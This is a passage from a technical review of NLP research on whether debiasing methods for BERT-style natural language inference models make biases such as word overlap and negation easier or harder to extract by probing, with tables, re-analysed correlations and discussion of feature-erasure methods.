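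| NegWords, SNLI | 2.01 | 3.48 | 4.41 to 5.24 | 80.5 | 80.1 to 82.9 |
| NegWords, MNLI | 1.57 | 2.42 | 2.60 to 2.85 | 76.7 | 75.6 to 77.8 |
| NegWords, FEVER | 1.64 | 2.97 | 3.00 to 3.31 | 56.0 | 56.2 to 62.2 |

With the MNLI results for Overlap and Subsequence included, a debiased model has higher compression than its ordinary counterpart in 46 of 50 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because the same models appear under several properties and all debiased models for a task share one baseline.

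The four exceptions all come from two SNLI models, ConfReg and pipeline DFL with TinyBERT, which improve on HANS while their compression falls. ConfReg falls from 4.6 to 4.2 on Overlap and from 5.4 to 4.4 on Subsequence, and pipeline DFL falls to 4.1 and 4.5. The other five SNLI models mostly show small rises. On Overlap, four of them score 4.9 or 5.0, close enough to the baseline that different seeds could explain the difference. Only DFL with explicit features, at 5.8, is clearly above the baseline. Mendelson and Belinkov write that most of the debiased models "largely surpass the baseline" on SNLI, which seems too strong.

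The order of the methods also reverses on SNLI. With a frozen TinyBERT, DFL gives higher Overlap compression than PoE on MNLI (4.8 against 3.6) but lower compression on SNLI (4.1 against 5.0). The results therefore do not support choosing one of these methods over another on the grounds that it encodes less bias.

For negation, the rise is largest on SNLI and smallest on FEVER. On FEVER, three of the seven increases are larger than seed variation would readily explain, and all three come from models steered by TinyBERT. The two claim-only models score about six points higher than the ordinary model on FEVER-Symmetric, but their compression barely changes (3.04 and 3.00).

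Extractability can also rise when robustness does not. On SNLI, pipeline DFL with TinyBERT raises NegWords compression from 3.48 to 5.13 but leaves accuracy on the hard subset at 80.5%. On MNLI, ConfReg has the highest NegWords compression, 2.85, but its accuracy on the hard subset is 76.6%, no better than the ordinary model's 76.7%. However, the hard subsets test reliance on negation only roughly, because the hypothesis-only classifier used to create them could use many other cues.

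### Stronger debiasing

The methods differ in several ways at once, including the loss, the bias-only model and sometimes the length of training. In a more controlled comparison, Mendelson and Belinkov trained DFL models on MNLI with an implicit bias-only model and γ set to 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the pair's weight drops from 0.1 at γ = 1 to 0.0001 at γ = 4.

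Compression increased with γ for both Overlap and Subsequence. This is good evidence that the training pressure itself makes overlap easier to extract, at least for DFL on MNLI. The plot does not include HANS accuracy, so it does not show whether the models with higher γ were also more robust.

### Comparison with linguistic properties

Debiasing might make many kinds of information easier to read, in which case the rise would have little to do with bias. To check this, Mendelson and Belinkov ran the SentEval tasks on their MNLI models, except the one that involves identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, because it would have taken much longer. The table gives compression, including the average over eight debiased models.

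| Property | Pre-trained | Ordinary | Debiased, average | Change from ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjacent words swapped | 2.41 | 1.61 | 1.67 | +4% |
| Two coordinated clauses swapped | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.50 | +1% |
| Number of the object | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.86 | +5% |
| One word replaced by an odd one | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.45 | +1% |
| Tense of the main verb | 3.05 | 2.38 | 2.52 | +6% |
| Sentence length | 2.19 | 1.49 | 2.24 | +50% |
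| Number of the subject | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.96 | +7% |
| Top-level phrase structure | 2.82 | 2.41 | 2.47 | +2% |
| Depth of the parse tree | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.56 | +2% |

Fine-tuning lowers compression for every linguistic property in the table (eight of nine, according to the paper's text) but raises it for overlap and negation. This contrast is the clearest sign that NLI training favors biased features in particular.

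The effect of debiasing is less clear. Mendelson and Belinkov describe the differences between debiased and ordinary models as "very subtle" and generally within a standard deviation. But all nine averages are higher in the debiased models, and the rise of 0.13 for the number of the subject is well above the standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05.

On MNLI, debiasing raises average compression by 34% for both Overlap and Subsequence, far more than for any linguistic property except length, where the ordinary model's score is unreliable. For NegWords the average rise is 12%, not much above the 7% for the number of the subject. The claim that debiasing amplifies biased features more than others is therefore well supported for overlap on MNLI but only weakly supported for negation.

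### Are the more robust models also the more biased inside?

Mendelson and Belinkov also make a stronger claim, that the more successfully a method debiases a model's predictions, the more accessible the bias becomes in the model's representations. As evidence, they report seven correlations between compression and robustness across the debiased models. They measure robustness as a model's gain over the ordinary model on the challenge set.

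Each correlation covers only six to eight models. For n models, a correlation is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test if its absolute value is at least

r* = t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For eight models, t is 2.447 and r* is 2.447/√(5.99 + 6) = 0.707. The last column of the table recomputes each correlation from the averages that the paper prints.

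| Property and dataset | Models | Published correlation | Needed for 5% level | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegWords, SNLI | 6 | 0.757 | 0.811 | 0.77 |
| NegWords, MNLI | 7 | −0.257 | 0.755 | −0.28 |
| NegWords, FEVER | 7 | 0.289 | 0.755 | 0.29 |
| Overlap, SNLI | 7 | 0.752 | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| Overlap, MNLI | 8 | 0.358 | 0.707 | 0.33 |
| Subsequence, SNLI | 7 | 0.672 | 0.755 | 0.57 |
| Subsequence, MNLI | 8 | 0.626 | 0.707 | 0.65 |

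None of the published correlations is significant at the 5% level. Overlap on SNLI is borderline, since the published value misses the threshold by 0.003 and the recomputed value is just above it. Six of the seven recomputed values are within about 0.03 of the published ones. The exception is Subsequence on SNLI, where the difference of 0.10 seems too large to be due to rounding.

The correlation between compression and robustness gains can also depend heavily on a single model. For FEVER, ConfReg has low compression and almost no gain in robustness, and leaving it out reduces the correlation from 0.29 to about zero.

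However, the samples are small, and a test on eight models would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about one time in four. Six of the seven correlations are positive, and the average of all seven is about 0.50, using Fisher's transformation and weighting by sample size. That would be clearly significant if the seven were independent. But the Overlap and Subsequence correlations come from the same models, and the two probes detect nearly the same thing. Without Subsequence, the average is 0.42 and barely significant at the 5% level, and some of the remaining correlations probably still share models.

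On MNLI, debiased models clearly have more extractable overlap than ordinary ones. The evidence that the most robust debiased models have the most extractable overlap is only suggestive. Adding the ordinary model as a ninth point raises the recomputed correlation for Overlap on MNLI from 0.33 to 0.66, so much of the apparent link between robustness and extractable overlap comes from the difference between debiasing and not debiasing.

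### Contrastive training lowers extractability

The methods so far act on the model's predictions and leave the encoder to adapt in whatever way reduces the loss. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, proposed a method that also acts on the vectors. Their *debiasing contrastive learning* (DCT) works as follows:

1. Train TinyBERT as the bias-only model, and collect the training pairs for which it gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6. These pairs probably contain a biased feature with an unusual label.
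2. For each training pair x, choose 150 *positives* from this collection. They have the same label as x, but their vectors are the least similar to that of x.
3. Choose as a *negative* the pair with a different label whose TinyBERT vector is closest to that of x. Add other negatives from a queue of stored vectors.
4. Train the encoder to move x towards its positives and away from its negatives.

For an entailment with full overlap, a positive might be an entailment whose sentences share few words, and a negative might be a full-overlap pair that is not an entailment. The encoder can then do well only by grouping pairs by their label and not by their overlap. If Φ(x) is the encoder's vector, Φ′ a slowly changing copy of the encoder, S⁺ the positives and S⁻ the negatives, the loss for x is

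L_DCT = −(1/|S⁺|) Σ_(j ∈ S⁺) log [ exp(Φ(x) · Φ′(x_j)/τ) / Σ_(k ∈ S⁻) exp(Φ(x) · Φ′(x_k)/τ) ].

The constant τ, set to 0.04, controls how sharply the loss concentrates on the closest vectors. The total loss is 0.9 times the ordinary cross-entropy plus 0.1 times L_DCT.

Lyu and colleagues ran the probes on BERT-base models trained with DCT or one of three older methods, all using TinyBERT as the bias-only model. The table shows compression on MNLI, and percent accuracy on MNLI's development set and on HANS. Their HANS scores combine entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they can't be compared with Mendelson and Belinkov's scores.

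| Method | Overlap | Subsequence | NegWords | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.29 | 3.21 | 2.44 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Reweighting | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.53 | 82.6 | 66.2 |
| PoE | 3.68 | 3.82 | 2.47 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| ConfReg | 4.34 | 4.03 | 2.70 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
| DCT | 2.79 | 2.76 | 1.88 | 84.2 | 68.3 |

The three older methods raise compression in all 21 comparisons across MNLI, SNLI and FEVER. This is a useful replication, although some of the increases are tiny and probe accuracy falls slightly in four of the nine SNLI comparisons.

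The replication also casts doubt on one of the exceptions. On SNLI, Mendelson and Belinkov found that Overlap compression fell with ConfReg, but Lyu and colleagues found that it rose from 4.39 to 5.20. The difference may be due to the bias-only model, which was TinyBERT in the replication and a BERT trained on 3,000 examples in the earlier experiment.

DCT lowers compression in every case that Lyu and colleagues measured, across three properties and three datasets. The largest fall is for NegWords on SNLI, from 4.08 to 2.25, and the smallest is for NegWords on FEVER, from 2.57 to 2.21. Robustness also improves. Accuracy rises from 72.7% to 86.4% on an SNLI challenge set that changes the word order, and from 56.5% to 63.3% on FEVER-Symmetric.

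Still, DCT does not erase the biases. For Overlap on MNLI, a probe on the DCT model is 85.4% accurate, compared with 77.4% for a probe on pre-trained BERT. In all seven combinations of property and dataset, DCT's compression is higher than Mendelson and Belinkov report for pre-trained BERT. DCT reverses between about a third and nine-tenths of the increase in compression from ordinary fine-tuning.

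DCT and PoE are one point apart on HANS, which is within the standard deviation of PoE's score. But PoE raises Overlap compression to 3.68, while DCT lowers it to 2.79. So two models can be about equally robust to overlap even when overlap is much easier to extract from one than from the other. The task-label shortcut is unlikely to explain this gap, because the similar HANS scores suggest that the two models label overlapping pairs as entailment about equally often.

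It is less clear which part of DCT is responsible. When Lyu and colleagues replaced its special choice of positives and negatives with standard supervised contrastive learning, HANS accuracy dropped to 63.2%, but they did not report compression for this version. DCT also adds the collected pairs to the training data, so some of the effect could come from seeing more counterexamples.

### Later uses of the probes

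Researchers have since used the probes to support claims that a new training method removes shortcuts. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2024) used them in *active learning*, where an algorithm chooses which unlabeled examples people should label next. Their algorithm, ALVIN, looks for examples whose vectors lie between those of typical and atypical members of a class, such as entailments with high and low word overlap.

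The ALVIN study trained BERT-base on 10% of an NLI dataset. Compression fell from 3.6 with randomly chosen examples to 2.4 with ALVIN for Overlap, and from 3.8 to 2.2 for Negation. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 53.6% on a stress test for word overlap, and from 37.5% to 48.3% on one for negation. The study used only three seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.5 for compression, but the drops in compression are large enough that they are probably real. They suggest that choosing better training examples can lower extractability without a special loss function.

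Korakakis and colleagues also write that earlier active learning methods make shortcuts more extractable. Their results for Overlap do not support this, since only one of the five earlier methods has higher compression than random selection, and only by 0.2. For Negation, three of the five have higher compression than random selection.

The same team returned to debiasing a year later. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, present a method called InterpoLL. It uses TinyBERT's mistakes to identify *minority examples*, where the usual shortcut fails. When training on any other example x_i, it mixes in the vector of a minority example x_j with the same label:

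z = (1 − λ) · Φ(x_i) + λ · Φ(x_j),

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. The classification layer receives z, so features that occur only in the typical examples become less useful for predicting the label.

The study compares ten methods with ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI. Besides PoE and ConfReg, these include GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group of examples; DFR, which retrains only the final classification layer; and CNC, another contrastive method.

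| Method | Overlap | Subsequence | Negation | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 62.4 |
| PoE | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 69.7 |
| ConfReg | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 71.9 |
| GroupDRO | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 72.5 |
| DFR | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 72.3 |
| CNC | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| InterpoLL | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 75.6 |

PoE and ConfReg make the biases easier to extract, as they did in the two earlier studies. The four methods not in the table score between 3.3 and 3.9 on Overlap. One of these, JTT, gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong. Its probe results are identical to PoE's, including the standard deviations. This looks like a copying error, so one of the two sets of results may be wrong.

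Korakakis and colleagues conclude that InterpoLL reduces shortcut features in the representations. But compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowers compression by only 0.2 on Overlap and Negation and not at all on Subsequence, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. It lowers probe accuracy by at most 0.3 points. It is safer to conclude that InterpoLL improves HANS accuracy by 13 points without the increase in extractability seen with PoE and ConfReg.

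These results also weaken the claim that robustness and extractability increase together. Across the ten methods, the correlation between Overlap compression and HANS accuracy is −0.51, the opposite sign to that on MNLI in the first study. It is not significant either (the threshold for ten methods is 0.63), and it depends heavily on InterpoLL, without which it is −0.29. The other nine methods all score between 69.7% and 72.5% on HANS, which leaves little variation for compression to explain.

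Absolute scores can be compared reliably only within a study. For ordinary BERT on MNLI, Subsequence compression is 3.2 in the first two studies and 2.5 in the 2025 one, a gap as large as many of the reported effects. The negation probe's accuracy also differs, at 85.2% in Mendelson and Belinkov's results and 95.1% in those of Korakakis and colleagues, although compression is similar. The probing data or the probe's training must differ between the studies.

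The DFR result is a partial check on the probe. DFR freezes the encoder, so the probe should find about as much bias as in the ordinary model, and it does. According to the same study, DFR adds ten points on HANS, which would mean that a new classification layer can make the predictions much more robust without changing the vectors.

A more recent experiment found no such gain. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose shortcuts as short programs, then checked which ones BERT relied on by editing them out of the input. They used the confirmed shortcuts to build balanced groups for DFR. On MNLI, retraining only BERT's final layer lowered accuracy by 3.4 points without a compensating gain in robustness. A version of PoE that gave those groups extra weight raised HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, the best result of the methods they tried on BERT. DFR may have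 helped in one study and not the other because the two studies built their groups differently.

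## Why can debiasing make a bias easier to read?

Most debiased BERT models rely less on overlap than an ordinary one does, yet a probe detects overlap more easily in their vectors. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) argues that these findings are compatible, because a model needs some biased features to get the right answer. Mendelson and Belinkov had already written that higher extractability is not necessarily a bad trait.

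### Irrelevant and necessary features

In film reviews, the name "Spielberg" may predict a positive label, but replacing it with another director's name doesn't change the sentiment. Negation, however, can affect the correct label. In one NLI example, the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". If we blank out "not", we can't tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

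Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities from research on causation. Let f be a feature of an example, c the rest of the example and y a label. The *probability of necessity* (PN) applies to an example that has both the feature and the label. It is the probability that changing the feature would change the label:

PN(f, y | c) = P( Y(not f) ≠ y | f, c, Y = y ).

The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) applies to an example that has neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label:

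PS(f, y | c) = P( Y(f) = y | not f, c, Y ≠ y ).

Here Y(f) is the label the example would have with the feature, and Y(not f) is the label after replacing the feature with a random alternative that fits the context. Averaging over contexts gives one PN and one PS for each feature and label. A director's name has a low PN and a low PS, which makes it an irrelevant feature. Negation has a high PN but a low PS, so it is necessary but not sufficient to determine the label.

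In the worked example for overlap, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the doctor". The premise entails the hypothesis and contains all of its words. Each row of the table replaces one word of the hypothesis with one that is not in the premise.

| New hypothesis | Word replaced | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher paid the doctor. | actor | neutral |
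| The actor liked the doctor. | paid | neutral |
| The actor paid the guard. | doctor | neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor. | the | entailment |

All four changes break full overlap, and three of them change the label. If these were the only replacements and were equally likely, PN would be 3/4 in this context. Joshi and colleagues don't assign probabilities but argue that a random replacement is rarely a synonym, so PN is high. PS is lower because, as HANS shows, full overlap does not guarantee entailment.

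They also estimated PN by having a language model fill in masked words in 20 random examples and labeling the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark. With 20 examples, the standard error of the first two is about 0.1, so both are distinguishable from punctuation but not from each other.

"Necessary" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. Over nine in ten entailed hypotheses in SNLI lack full overlap, so entailment doesn't require it. The edits can also change the meaning along with the overlap. Replacing "actor" with "teacher" breaks the overlap, but the label changes because the hypothesis now says someone else paid. The last edit in the table breaks the overlap while barely changing the meaning, and the label stays the same. The high PN for overlap may therefore reflect the importance of the individual words.

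The argument seems stronger for negation than for overlap. Still, a model that compares the hypothesis with the premise has to work out which words match. Full overlap means that every word has a match, so a sound comparison could easily produce information about overlap as a by-product.

### Sequences with the symbol 2

In natural data, a feature's usefulness is hard to separate from its correlation with the label, so Joshi and colleagues built two artificial tasks with sequences of ten numbers. In both, the biased feature is the presence of the number 2. In the first task, the label is 1 if the first two numbers are identical. In the second, a 2 anywhere in the sequence reverses that label.

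| First two identical? | Contains a 2? | Label in first task | Label in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 |

If all four rows are equally common, the 2 does not predict the label in either task. But a model has to check for a 2 to solve the second task, while it can ignore the 2 in the first.

They trained small recurrent networks on datasets where the correlation between the 2 and the label ranged from none to strong, then probed the last layer. In the first task, compression fell as the correlation weakened. In the second task, it stayed high even with no correlation. The second result is good evidence that removing a correlation from the training data does not necessarily remove the feature from the vectors.

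However, the second task is an imperfect model of overlap. Adding a 2 to a sequence labeled 0 changes the label to 1, so by the formal definition the 2 is sufficient as well as necessary. The experiment shows what happens when a model needs a feature but does not reproduce the low sufficiency that makes overlap a misleading shortcut.

### Exclamation marks in MNLI

For a more realistic test, Joshi and colleagues added an irrelevant feature to MNLI by editing the ends of hypotheses. In the edited data, 25% of examples ended in "!!", and 90% of those were neutral. They then trained RoBERTa-large normally and with four debiasing methods. One of these, subsampling, discards training pairs until the labels are equally common with and without the feature. The table gives the probe's compression, with its percent accuracy in brackets.

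| Method | Overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.5 (90.5) | 2.6 (86.7) | 47.6 (100) |
| Subsampling | 3.6 (91.5) | 2.6 (87.8) | 10.2 (97.7) |
| PoE | 4.2 (91.3) | 2.8 (88.9) | 42.9 (99.9) |
| DFL | 3.9 (88.3) | 2.9 (89.2) | 48.5 (100) |
| GroupDRO | 4.7 (91.5) | 2.8 (89.8) | 14.7 (100) |

No method lowers compression for overlap or negation, while subsampling and GroupDRO lower it sharply for "!!". This supports the distinction between necessary features and irrelevant ones such as "!!". But after subsampling, a probe still detects "!!" 97.7% of the time, and compression for "!!" is 10.2, more than twice the highest score for overlap.

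PoE and DFL barely change the score for "!!", although the mark is just as irrelevant under those methods. A rough calculation suggests why DFL has so little effect, assuming that the three labels are equally common overall and that the bias-only model sees only the mark. After weighting with γ = 1, neutral makes up 49% of the marked pairs and 20% of the others, so the mark still points towards neutral. With γ = 2, the shares are 9% and 27%, so the mark points away from neutral. In both cases the mark helps to predict the label, so encoding it can still reduce the training loss.

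The same calculation may explain why extractability can rise after debiasing. If a model needs overlap, we should expect extractability to stay high, but not necessarily to rise. Subsampling, which removes the correlation most directly, raises overlap compression by only 0.1 and leaves negation unchanged. The other three methods produce the larger increases. With DFL, strong weighting can make the rare counterexamples outweigh the typical pairs, so overlap becomes a sign of non-entailment. A model trained this way has to treat overlapping pairs as exceptions, and encoding overlap clearly also helps with that. This would fit the finding that compression rises with γ.

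PoE may create a similar incentive. Training pushes the combined prediction towards the true label probabilities p*(y), so the ideal main model satisfies

p_m(y) ∝ p*(y) / p_b(y).

The main model has to lower its entailment score for pairs where the bias-only model raises its own, and detecting overlap helps the main model find those pairs. The main model could ignore overlap if overlap and the other evidence were independent given the label, but this seems unlikely because the evidence about who did what to whom comes from the same words. Neither explanation has direct experimental support yet.

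An irrelevant feature can also stop influencing predictions while remaining in the vectors. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes a classifier if it is not optimal in several training environments at once. They created two environments in which a shortcut predicted the label more strongly in one than in the other. They kept the encoder frozen and trained only a linear layer, so any probe of the encoder's vectors would have scored the same before and after training.

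When the test data reversed the shortcut, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The IRM penalty needed more careful tuning when the shortcut was an actor's name, which carried meaning of its own. These were single-text tasks, but the contrast resembles the one between "!!" and negation.

### Balanced training and challenge sets

If the two kinds of feature differ in this way, balanced data should also affect a model's predictions differently for each kind. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on MNLI pairs with high overlap (more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise), with all three labels equally common, so overlap could not predict the label. The model still did badly on pairs with less than 20% overlap, especially entailments. In the same experiment with "!!", models did about equally well on pairs with and without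 the mark.

High-overlap entailments often depend on a synonym, such as "whole week" and "entire week". Low-overlap entailments often require world knowledge, such as that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. A model trained only on high-overlap entailments has little chance to learn the reasoning that low-overlap ones require. Balancing removes a misleading correlation, but it can't supply missing examples of that reasoning.

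Joshi and colleagues make a related point about challenge sets. A test that keeps overlap fixed while changing the label must change something else, such as the grammar, so a model might answer wrongly because the grammar is unfamiliar. To illustrate this, they compared accuracy on HANS with accuracy on MNLI development pairs that have more than 80% overlap.

| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI, entailed | MNLI, not entailed |
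|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

They suggest that HANS tests constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive. The cutoff of 80% probably matters more, at least for BERT. Every HANS pair has full overlap, while the MNLI subset also includes pairs with one or two new words. On SNLI, whose sentences do not come from templates, Rajaee and colleagues found almost the same gap for BERT between pairs with full overlap and pairs just below it. A fairer comparison would use only MNLI pairs with full overlap.

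### Erasing the feature

A more direct test of necessity is to remove the feature from a trained model's vectors and see whether accuracy falls. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this in steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the vectors, and call its weights w.
2. Remove the part of each vector x that lies along w: x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) w.
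3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until a classifier can do no better than chance.

For example, if x = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then w · x is 4 and w · w is 2, so x′ is (3, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (1, −1). The old classifier's weighted sum is zero for this and every other projected vector. A new classifier may still predict the feature from another direction, so the procedure has to repeat.

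Joshi and colleagues started from a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on data in which overlap did not predict the label. They gradually erased overlap from the first token's 1,024-dimensional vector, regularly training new linear classifiers for overlap and for the NLI task. After about 300 iterations, the overlap probe's accuracy fell sharply, and so did NLI accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap. They plot the second drop but don't give a number for it. Average NLI accuracy over all development pairs fell less, and erasing "!!" had no significant effect on accuracy. When they erased negation, NLI accuracy held up for longer, then dropped suddenly.

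This would be expected if overlap forms part of composite features, such as overlap combined with a particular word order. Removing overlap would then damage the combinations that a model needs to get the hardest pairs right. But each iteration removes one direction, so 300 iterations remove up to 29% of the vector's dimensions, and some of the loss could come from removing so many dimensions. The result for "!!" partly controls for this, to the extent that as many directions were removed, but it used a model trained on different data.

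A comparison with removing the same number of random directions would be more convincing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports such a control for small language models, with up to 256 of 768 directions removed. On a task about whether a count is odd or even, removing the probed directions from Pythia-160M reduced its performance by 71%, compared with 2% for random directions. On a task about nested brackets, the reductions were 92% and 42%. Removing random directions can therefore also reduce performance substantially, depending on the task.

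*Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) removes much less. For a feature with two values, let δ be the difference between the average vectors with and without the feature, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the vectors vary together. The edited vector is

x′ = x − δ · [ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ] / [ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ].

LEACE edits the vectors in a single step so that pairs with the feature have the same average vector as pairs without it. A linear classifier trained on the edited vectors with a standard loss such as cross-entropy can predict the feature no better than one that ignores the vectors. Among linear edits that make these averages equal, LEACE changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the feature.

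Erasure can be very useful when the feature is irrelevant. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a text's language from document vectors. For German and Italian texts, the share of matching documents among the top ten search results rose from 9.3% to 93.0% with one encoder. According to the paper, LEACE may also remove information that other tasks need.

The evidence on overlap is mixed. Ravuru and Srivastava found that LEACE raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs but lowered it on entailed ones. Their result may differ from that of Joshi and colleagues because the latter balanced their data before training. If a model has learned to treat overlap as a sign of entailment, erasing overlap removes a misleading cue.

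### Why can contrastive training lower extractability?

Contrastive training seems to contradict the argument that a better model must encode overlap. On MNLI, the DCT method of Lyu and colleagues made overlap harder to extract and still raised accuracy on HANS.

The two results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish what the network computes from what its last vector contains. A model may need overlap at some point in its computation, but the classification layer needs only enough information to choose a label. BERT-base could compare the words in its middle layers, combine overlap with word order to work out the answer, and discard the information about overlap before the last layer. A probe on the last vector would then detect less of that information, even though the model still depends on overlap.

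Ordinary fine-tuning does little to make the encoder discard bias information. Cross-entropy only requires the classification layer to score the right label highest, so two sentence pairs labeled entailment can have quite different vectors. DCT penalizes those differences directly.

Lyu and colleagues plotted the vectors of 200 overlapping HANS pairs, half of them entailments, in two dimensions. The labels were mixed together in ordinary BERT but easier to tell apart in the DCT model. This fits the idea that DCT arranges the last vector by label, though a plot of 200 pairs is weak evidence.

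DCT also leaves a good deal of information about overlap in the vector. The probe's accuracy is still several points higher than it could probably reach from the correct label alone, so the vector seems to contain something about overlap beyond the label, though the model's own predictions could explain part of the difference.

Unlike DCT, INLP changes the vectors after the encoder has finished training. If overlap and a useful composite feature share a direction, INLP removes both, and only the new linear classifier can adapt. Under DCT, the encoder can learn to store the useful feature separately or to finish the computation earlier.

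Probing every layer would test this explanation. If overlap is as easy to extract from the middle layers of a DCT model as from those of an ordinary one, and becomes harder to extract only near the end, both groups can be right. If it becomes harder to extract in every layer while HANS accuracy rises, overlap is probably less necessary than Joshi and colleagues suppose. Erasing overlap from the last vector of a DCT model would be a second test. If the encoder has finished using overlap by that point, accuracy should fall only slightly.

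### Extractability before fine-tuning

The measurements so far come from models that have already learned the task. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured extractability before fine-tuning to see whether it predicts which features a model will come to rely on. They wanted to explain why fine-tuned BERT often judges entailment by word overlap, even though other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy.

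Their hypothesis has two parts. A model is more likely to adopt the right feature if that feature is easy to extract compared with the biased one, and if the training data contains more counterexamples, where the biased feature occurs alone. They measured relative extractability as

MDL(s) / MDL(t),

where s is the biased feature and t the *target feature*, which always determines the label. A higher ratio means that the target feature is easier to extract relative to the bias.

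They first trained a recurrent network on number sequences, again with the presence of a 2 as the biased feature. When the target was the presence of a 1, the two features were about equally easy to extract, with description lengths of 0.29 kilobits for the target and 0.36 for the bias. The network stopped relying on the 2 when counterexamples made up just 0.1% of the training data. When the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the target's description length was 398 kilobits, and the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

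Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pre-trained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of target and biased features. In one pair, the biased feature was the presence of a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, because "ever" must be within the scope of the negation. The negation is necessary here but not sufficient, as in NLI.

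For each pair of features, the study measured the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model almost perfectly ignored the bias (an F-score above 0.99). The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the bias, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and this share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In most cases, relative extractability predicted this share better than the extractability of either feature alone.

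These are correlations over sentences built from templates, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. They also measured description length by training the whole model, so their values aren't comparable with the compression scores from Mendelson and Belinkov's probes.

Because the ratio matters, a debiased model might rely less on overlap even though overlap has become easier to extract from its encoder. This could happen if debiasing made the relation between the actor and the doctor easier still to extract. A probe for overlap alone would then make the bias appear to have grown. Neither Mendelson and Belinkov nor Joshi and colleagues measured the extractability of such a target feature. One could measure it on HANS by training a probe to separate entailed from non-entailed pairs that all have full overlap.

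## Does a high probe score show that the model uses the bias?

It does not. A high score shows that a simple classifier can predict the property from the vector, but the model's own classification layer may not respond to that information. Studies of dataset bias make three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The data contain the bias. In the training set, pairs with the property have a different mix of labels from pairs without it.
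- The representation encodes the property. A probe predicts it from the vector better than suitable baselines do.
- The prediction depends on the property. Changing the property while keeping the correct label fixed changes the model's output.

For overlap on MNLI, the counts by McCoy and colleagues support the first claim, Mendelson and Belinkov's probes support the second, and the failures on HANS suggest the third. For other properties, one claim can be true when the next is false.

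### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a model encodes a property that can't help it predict the label. They built *control datasets*, subsets of MNLI in which every sentence has the same value of one property. In the first, the main verb of every premise and hypothesis is in the past tense, so tense carries no information about the label. They trained some sentence encoders on this subset and others on a random sample of MNLI of the same size, then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject is singular or plural, and again for the object.

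The table gives the probes' percent accuracy for one of the encoders, a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Chance is 50%. The network started from either GloVe word vectors, pre-trained on a large body of text, or random vectors.

| Property | GloVe, random sample | GloVe, control set | Random vectors, random sample | Random vectors, control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
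| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probes detected the property almost as well when encoders were trained on control sets, where the property was useless for the task, as when they were trained on random samples. Across four encoders with GloVe vectors, the largest drop was 2.6 points. Much of the information evidently came from the pre-trained word vectors, but even without them, probe scores were about the same for the control sets and the random samples.

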